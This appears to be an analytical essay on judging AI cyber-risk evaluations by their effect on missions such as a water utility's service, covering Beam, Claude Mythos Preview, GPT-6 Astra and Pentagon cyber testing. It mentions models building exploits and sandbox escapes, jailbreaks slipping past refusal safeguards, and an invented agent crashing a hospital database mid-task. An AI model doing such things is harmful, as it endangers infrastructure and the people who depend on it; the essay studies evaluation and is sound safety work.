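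Many thresholds also depend on words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which Jackson and colleagues criticise as open to interpretation. A few developers have used numbers. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI proposed a doubling of operators' productivity in an early framework but later removed it. xAI defined catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

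Putting a number on a threshold makes it clearer but not necessarily testable. The invented outage costs about $46,600 in lost sales and bottled water, so it would take about 21,500 such outages to reach xAI's $1 billion threshold. The evaluator could measure one outage precisely and still know almost nothing about whether the model would cross that threshold, because that depends on how many utilities attackers could hit.

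### The evidence for Beam

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows the gap between harms and tests unusually clearly. Beam is an open-weight model, so Reflection AI can't withdraw it once people have downloaded it. The company considers two kinds of cyber danger. One is a major attack on infrastructure that kills or injures people, does enormous economic damage or seriously interrupts essential services. The other is a broader shift in favour of attackers.

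As evidence, Reflection AI reports results on 50 flag challenges from Irregular. Ten require long, multi-stage attacks and 40 test individual skills. Beam could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge and received no partial credit. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. On the 14 hard challenges, it outscored all rivals except one, or a few that were tied. It failed the single expert challenge.

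Reflection AI rated the cyber risk "Limited", meaning that Beam doesn't materially change the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The best two models in its comparison solved 31 of the 50 challenges. These results are reasonable evidence of relative skill, which matters because an attacker who can already download a stronger model gains less from Beam. Reflection AI also considered the tools that attackers already have and the benefits of open models for defenders.

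The same flags are much weaker evidence about attacks on infrastructure. None of the challenges measures a loss of water or power, and Reflection AI itself calls them only a proxy for real operations, where attackers face active defences. The comparison also has the weakness that Jackson and colleagues identify, because every developer could show that its model is no worse than the last open one without anyone having shown that the last one was safe.

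A low score on flags doesn't rule out real-world harm, because an agent can cause serious damage without completing its task, as agent B did when it crashed the invented hospital's database. This is a problem for Reflection AI's argument that success at flags is necessary, though not sufficient, evidence of real-world uplift. A low score may also reflect a poor setup. Oddly, Beam missed five of the easy challenges, nearly all of which most other models solved, while doing comparatively well on the hard ones. Reflection AI ran Beam with general-purpose software that it hadn't tuned for cyber tasks, and accepts that better software could raise the score materially. It considers the gap to a fully autonomous attacker too wide for this to change its conclusion. Running Beam again with tuned software would test that.

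If Reflection AI wanted evidence about disruption, it could have three groups of novices attack the same simulated utility, one using Beam, one using a rival open model and one using no AI. If the Beam group caused no more disruption than the rival model's group, this would support the "Limited" rating much more directly. If both groups caused far more disruption than the group without AI, the test would also reveal a danger that the relative rating leaves out.

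### From one utility to other missions

Even a well-run trial at one water utility is weak evidence about the next. Suppose that a model causes a serious outage in 50% of attacks on average, but that the rate varies between utilities with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The uncertainty in an estimate of the average is:

variance of the estimate = variance between utilities ÷ number of utilities + variance between runs ÷ total number of runs

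The standard error is about 25 points with 100 runs at one randomly chosen utility, but about 9 points with ten runs at each of ten utilities. More runs at one utility make the estimate for that utility more precise but barely improve the estimate for the others. The utilities should also be a representative sample, and those that volunteer for a test probably have better defences than those with no staff to answer the invitation.

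Generalising to another kind of mission is harder. An agent that takes over a water utility's office network could probably take over a similar network at a benefits office, because the machines and passwords work in the same way. The effect on the mission doesn't transfer as easily. The benefits office has no tank of stored water to keep its service running while it recovers, but it may be able to delay a payment run by a day without anyone going hungry.

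An evaluator can test this kind of inference. Before the agent attacks a simulated hospital, the evaluator could use the results from the utility and the benefits office to predict how often the agent will get in and how long treatment will be delayed. If the prediction about access is accurate but the one about delay is badly wrong, the evaluator has reason to generalise about access only. One bad prediction is enough to show that a proposed rule is unreliable, though two or three missions are too few to establish a general rule.

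If the agent stops the water supply in one realistic test, it has shown that it can disrupt infrastructure. Failing that test doesn't show that it can't, because it might still succeed against a hospital, a weaker utility or the same utility at a busier time. Evaluators should therefore name the mission they tested even when the result is reassuring.

A well-formed finding states the mission, the defenders, the comparison, the effect and the uncertainty. For the invented trial, it might read:

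> In a simulation of one water utility, novices with the new model left 9,000 households without safe pressure for 2 hours and 40 minutes in 9 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 of 20 with existing AI and 2 of 20 with no AI. The increase over no AI was 35 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 57). The simulation used scripted operators, who got a technician to the pumps after 2 hours and 10 minutes. We do not know how often anyone would attempt this or how other utilities would fare.

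## Whether mission judgments lead to better decisions

A utility manager could believe a test's finding and still do exactly what she had already planned. A finding is relevant to a decision if a different result would have changed that decision. Evaluators can check this before running the test by asking whoever will decide to write down what they would do after each possible result. If every answer is the same, the test can't help with that decision.

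A rough formula also takes the cost into account:

value of a test = chance that it changes the decision × benefit of the change − cost of the test

Suppose a government has to choose between two ways of protecting water utilities, and the worse choice would waste $5 million. A mission test costs $400,000. If the test has a 20% chance of preventing the worse choice, it saves an average of $1 million, or $600,000 after subtracting its cost. If the chance is only 2%, the government loses an average of $300,000 by running the test.

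The table gives examples for four kinds of decision.

| Decision | A mission result that could change it | When no mission result would |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model | The model adds little to the harm attackers can already do | The developer would hold the model back because of what it can break into |
| Whom to give access | Nearly all the added harm comes from novices | Only a few trusted partners would get access anyway |
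| Which safeguards to add | Long outages depend on one step, such as deleting backups | The developer already plans to block every request of that kind |
| What to repair first | The easiest break-in does no harm to the service | All the repairs are cheap enough to do this week |

To illustrate the last row with numbers, suppose an agent attacks the invented water utility through three weaknesses, with ten runs for each weakness.

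| Weakness | Successful runs | Loss per success (household-hours) | Average loss per run (household-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office file server | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Pump controller | 6 | 24,000 | 14,400 |
| Remote login to the treatment plant | 2 | 90,000 | 18,000 |

A manager with time for one repair would choose the file server if she saw only the success rates, and the remote login if she saw the losses. Ten runs are too few to rank the login above the controller with any confidence, but both clearly matter more than the server. That ranking changes if the agent reached the other two systems through the file server. Repairing the server would then block both routes, so she needs to know the agent's path as well as the losses. In that case the success rates would also have led her to the right repair, but only by coincidence.

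### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this decision largely to the model's cyber abilities and adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. Anthropic was therefore free to consider any evidence it thought relevant.

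Most of the evidence concerned flaws in real software. The model could find zero-days, flaws still unknown to a program's makers, and turn them into working attacks on major operating systems and browsers. On a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, it reproduced 83% on the first attempt, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved all 35 flag challenges in each of ten trials, but Anthropic considered that benchmark too easy to be informative.

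Another test used crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of the Firefox browser. The models had to turn a crash into an attack that ran their own code. Mythos Preview did this with four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 managed it with only one, and not reliably. Anthropic had left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, so a successful attack in this test would not by itself be enough to take over somebody's machine.

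Outside testers also ran an early version on cyber ranges. It completed a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, but failed on a range with industrial equipment. Anthropic concluded that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak defences.

None of this was a mission judgment, and one probably wouldn't have changed the decision. Anthropic said it was worried that broad access to the model could speed up attacks through newly found flaws. If it had also tested the model against a hospital, a water utility and a payroll office, and none had lost more than five minutes of service, the results would have covered only three organisations, while a vast number use the software containing the flaws. A severe outage at all three would have supported the restriction that Anthropic chose without such a test.

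The failure on the industrial range supports this reading. It was the most reassuring result about physical disruption that Anthropic had, and the company acknowledged that it limited the size of the advance. Anthropic restricted the model all the same. If the model had found no zero-days, on the other hand, the main published reason for the restriction would have disappeared. (Companies may have reasons they don't publish, so outsiders can only apply the test to the stated ones.)

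Mission judgments could have mattered more to the details of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic monitors three kinds of cyber request: those that are almost never innocent, such as making a computer worm; those that are sometimes innocent but could do great harm, such as developing an exploit; and those that are often innocent, such as looking for vulnerabilities. It didn't block any of them for the trusted partners, but it plans to block the first kind and most of the second in models it releases generally. A mission test might show that the longest outages come from something that looks like ordinary administration, such as changing the backup schedule. That result, which a test of exploits would not produce, would give Anthropic a reason to look for malicious uses of those requests too.

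### Calling GPT-6 Astra critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in its model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from evaluations over the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The pause was a reversible precaution, and waiting for a mission test would have defeated its purpose.

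On September 1, OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the "Critical" threshold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. These were all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the second benchmark and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find.

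Experts then directed it at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to full control.

A mission judgment could hardly have changed Astra's "Critical" designation, because the threshold depends on attacks against hardened systems and doesn't mention harm to anyone's work. Astra would still have been "Critical" if it had built the same attacks and every simulated hospital had carried on treating patients. OpenAI's definition excluded most evidence about missions, whereas Anthropic's decision could in principle have taken it into account, although the evidence probably wouldn't have changed that decision.

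The decision to release Astra on September 3, with stronger protections, was by contrast based on OpenAI's judgment that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" (*Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers. Judging whether the remaining risk is small enough requires some idea of how much harm would get past the safeguards.

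OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of whether it could be tricked into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Like a flag score, this figure counts every case equally, though the 8.5% that got through might have been the least useful to an attacker or the most. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including filters and monitoring, so the true chance could be much lower.

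A trial like the one proposed for Beam could test this directly, with skilled attackers using the public version of Astra and all its safeguards. If they caused much longer outages than similar attackers with an older model, OpenAI would have had a reason to delay Astra or restrict more of its abilities. A mission judgment had a better chance of changing this decision than any other decision about Astra.

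Access to hardened software was therefore enough to justify caution for both companies. A mission judgment is more likely to affect a decision when a developer wants to relax a restriction, or when a model is capable enough to cause concern but not so capable that the developer would restrict it regardless of the test result.

### Whether the military repairs what it finds

The US military has judged cyber attacks by their effects on missions for more than a decade, so its record should offer some evidence about whether such findings lead to repairs, but much of that record is secret. For example, the cyber findings on recent upgrades to the Tomahawk cruise missile system are in a classified report.

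The most direct public evidence is favourable. In its report on fiscal year 2023, DOT&E wrote that the military's major commands almost always did better in cyber assessments after receiving its recommendations, which suggests that somebody acted on the findings. But the claim comes from the office that made the recommendations, and the commands may also have improved because their staff had practised against similar attackers. A command could also improve and still do badly, since fairly simple attacks by radio caused critical disruptions to missions that same year.

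DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives survivability results for 12 whole systems assessed that year. DOT&E judged six survivable, two partially survivable and four not survivable. The failures were mainly due to cyber weaknesses. The survivable share was 50%, up from 30% (40 of 132 systems) over the previous nine years. These figures can't show whether programmes repaired earlier faults, because DOT&E assesses different systems each year, survivability also covers physical attack, and with only 12 systems the 95% interval for the 50% figure runs from 21% to 79%.

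Some recommendations clearly go unanswered for years. DOT&E repeated recommendations from fiscal 2023 and 2024 for the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a set of systems that US Cyber Command is assembling for its own operations. One was to finish writing the requirements. But DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the systems' mission would withstand a cyber attack, so this case doesn't show anyone ignoring a mission judgment.

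The Navy was also still working through recommendations from 2021 and 2023 on the president's new helicopter. The public article doesn't list these recommendations, so they may have little to do with cyber attacks. The delay still shows that a programme can accept a recommendation and take years to act on it.

Even a prompt repair may not protect the mission for long. According to ExecutiveGov, DOT&E warned in its fiscal 2018 report of new vulnerabilities and techniques that could counter the defenders' fixes. Counting completed repairs would not reveal this, so it would be better to measure whether an attack by a new team does less damage to the same mission.

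The military record gives some reason to think that mission-based tests lead to improvements, but it doesn't show that they do so better than a list of weaknesses would, because the commands received both. Someone might have changed a default password because it could lead to late ship reports, or simply because it was a default password.

### The 2025 cuts

Someone with authority and expertise also has to press for action on a finding. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions the law didn't require and to reduce its civilian staff. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that his memo projected savings of $300 million a year.

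The table gives the number of authorised civilian posts reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. It combines the four groups that oversee air, naval, space and land systems.

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Air, naval, space and land groups | 62 | 17 | 28 |
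| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber programme got nearly all its posts back, but the other groups had fewer than half of theirs. Those shortages may affect mission judgments even with the cyber posts mostly restored, because those judgments also need people who know the ships, aircraft and vehicles. The land group had the largest reduction, from 19 posts to 5. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that staff had to cover fields outside their expertise.

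DOT&E also oversaw fewer programmes, 173 in fiscal 2025 compared with 265 the year before. Officials decided that some no longer needed oversight. Others had ended or merged with other programmes, so the drop doesn't mean that 92 systems lost oversight.

The loss of senior civilians could also weaken the office's influence. A letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes GAO's finding that these posts had put DOT&E "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. Their removal affected how relevant the armed services thought the office was to decisions. Even a good mission judgment will do little to improve decisions if a general can ignore the person who presents it.

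The effect on the tests is harder to see. DOT&E judged 16 of 26 tests fully adequate in fiscal 2025, a share similar to earlier years. But that fiscal year ended four months after Hegseth's order, and much of the testing had taken place before it. DOT&E plans to study the gaps in expertise left by cuts to the testing workforce. Before the staff partly recovered, Robert Behler, a former head of the office, doubted that about 30 people could do all the work the law requires, according to CBS News.

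### What mission judgments offer a decision maker

Mission judgments let people rank findings by harm, as the utility manager did with her three weaknesses. A developer can prioritize safeguards the same way, starting with the requests that lead to the longest outages.

Mission judgments also use terms that the people in charge already understand. A mayor may not know what an intruder can do with control of a Windows network, but she knows what it means for 9,000 households to lose water pressure. David Slater, co-founder of the AI security testing firm Armadin, says today's tests are "very far away from measuring" whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment, according to The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026). Slater has a commercial interest in this criticism, but the industry has begun to move in the same direction.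 Anthropic said it would build a benchmark with Amazon, Google and Microsoft that scores a jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, by its impact as well as by whether it works.

Mission judgments are easy to understand, but that doesn't always lead to better decisions. A vivid description of an outage may frighten a mayor into buying the wrong defence, especially if she doesn't ask how likely the outage is or whether attackers could have caused it without AI.

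Mission judgments also reward resilience. Hand switches don't change the task completion score, so a manager whose budget depends on that score has no reason to install them. With a mission judgment, she can show the board that the same attack now causes a loss of pressure for ten minutes instead of two hours and forty minutes. Skilled people also contribute to resilience. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers 49 assessments in fiscal 2022, found that even a partial move to "zero trust", in which a network keeps checking users and devices after they are inside, could help protect missions if well-trained defenders implemented it.

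### The objections

Cost is the most obvious objection. In those 49 assessments, shortages of money and staff limited how well even the Pentagon's teams could imitate a hostile state. An AI company would have to pay for operators, simulators and engineers as well as attackers, possibly again for every mission.

Evaluators can reply that they need a mission test only when the result could change a decision, and that they can use cheap scores to find the models and attacks that matter. Software may reduce the cost further. The Pentagon's COLE program models networks and predicts the effects of cyber attacks, and its developers completed assessments of two aircraft in fiscal 2025. But predictions need checking, and the only two test documents that DOT&E rejected that year did not provide the resources needed to validate their simulations.

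Mission judgments are subjective, since someone has to choose the mission, the levels and the experts. But leaving the judgment out of the report doesn't remove it from the decision. An official who reads "three captures in five runs" still has to decide how bad that is, usually alone and with less information than the evaluator had. If the evaluator writes the judgment down, others can dispute it. Flag scores also depend on choices, such as the token limit, though two people will nearly always get the same score from the same log.

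Comparing models is a more serious difficulty. If one company reports a three-hour outage at its simulated hospital and another reports 20 minutes at its own, nobody can tell which model is more dangerous. A shared range with fixed defenders would allow a fair comparison, but developers would soon train or tune their models on problems like it, as they do with other benchmarks. The best solution is probably to publish both mission results and task completion scores, and use the scores to follow models over time. This matters less to the manager of a single utility, who is comparing repairs to her own network rather than models.

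Mission judgments may also arrive too late. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be "Critical". A full Pentagon-style table-top exercise takes at least 63 days, counting preparation and analysis, and doesn't produce a working range. A developer that started one when it saw the first alarming scores would have finished more than a month after the release.

Most of that time, though, goes into learning about the mission, which doesn't change with each model. A developer could prepare a hospital, a water utility and a payments office before a new model arrives. The Pentagon is also trying to test earlier. DOT&E wants testers to find cyber weaknesses while they are much cheaper to fix, and the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace* states that even prototypes need developmental cyber tests before they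 enter a formal buying programme. However, flags and tests on real software will remain the better choice when a warning is needed within days.

The most dangerous error is to be falsely reassured by a test on a well-defended range. The invented water attack caused no loss when a technician was at the pumps. But if one in ten similar utilities has nobody on call until 7:00 a.m., a successful attack on a randomly chosen utility would cause an average loss of at least 5,850 household-hours. An official who read only the test result might decide that the agent was harmless.

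Weak attackers create the same problem. Jordan Smith, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, describes an older DOT&E report in which the Pentagon's own attackers were finding some systems harder to penetrate. DOT&E didn't conclude that the systems were safe, because real adversaries were improving too. It warned that tests without a fully representative attacker could leave defenders with "a false sense of confidence".

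Testing against several kinds of defender reduces this risk, and so does keeping the access score in the report. "The agent reached the pumps in six of ten runs, and a technician restarted them at once" reassures a reader much less than "no loss of service". But this doesn't help if the reader remembers only that the technician restarted the pumps. A developer therefore shouldn't remove a safeguard because of one good mission result, although one bad result may be enough to justify adding one.

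### An experiment with decision makers

The decisions about Mythos Preview and Astra don't show what the same people would have done with the other kind of report, but an experiment could test whether the kind of report changes decisions. Researchers would take the logs from a set of attacks on one simulated utility and write three reports, one with task completion scores, one with mission effects and one with both. They would then randomly assign 132 utility managers to the reports, 44 to each.

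Every manager would get the same list of eight possible repairs and enough money for two. The researchers would make the chosen repairs on the range, attack it again and measure how much of the original loss the repairs had prevented. If managers' results had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, groups of 44 managers would give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two kinds of report.

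The comparison could easily be biased towards the mission report. Managers who read it would learn which losses the researchers planned to measure, so the researchers should tell all the managers at the start that the aim is to keep water flowing. They should also use a different agent for the second round of attacks, because a report that detailed the first agent's habits would otherwise seem more useful than it was. The account of the outage would also be more engaging than a list of scores. To separate the effect of the information from that of the storytelling, the researchers could accompany the scores with an equally long and lively account of the break-in.

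Release decisions are harder to study because tests on a cyber range can't show which decision is right. Researchers could instead give officials different facts about a new model. Half of the officials would read that it causes a long outage that existing models can't cause. The other half would read that it causes the same outage, but that existing models do so just as often. Officials who understood the report would restrict the model more often in the first case. If they restricted it equally often in both, they would have reacted with alarm to the outage without considering whether existing models could cause it too.

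Someone with access to classified military records could look for similar evidence by checking whether programmes repaired weaknesses sooner when testers had tied them to a mission effect than when they appeared only in a scan. But testers probably tie the worst weaknesses to missions, and programmes would repair those sooner anyway. Withholding the mission effect from a randomly chosen half of the reports would solve this problem, but no navy should do that with a real ship.
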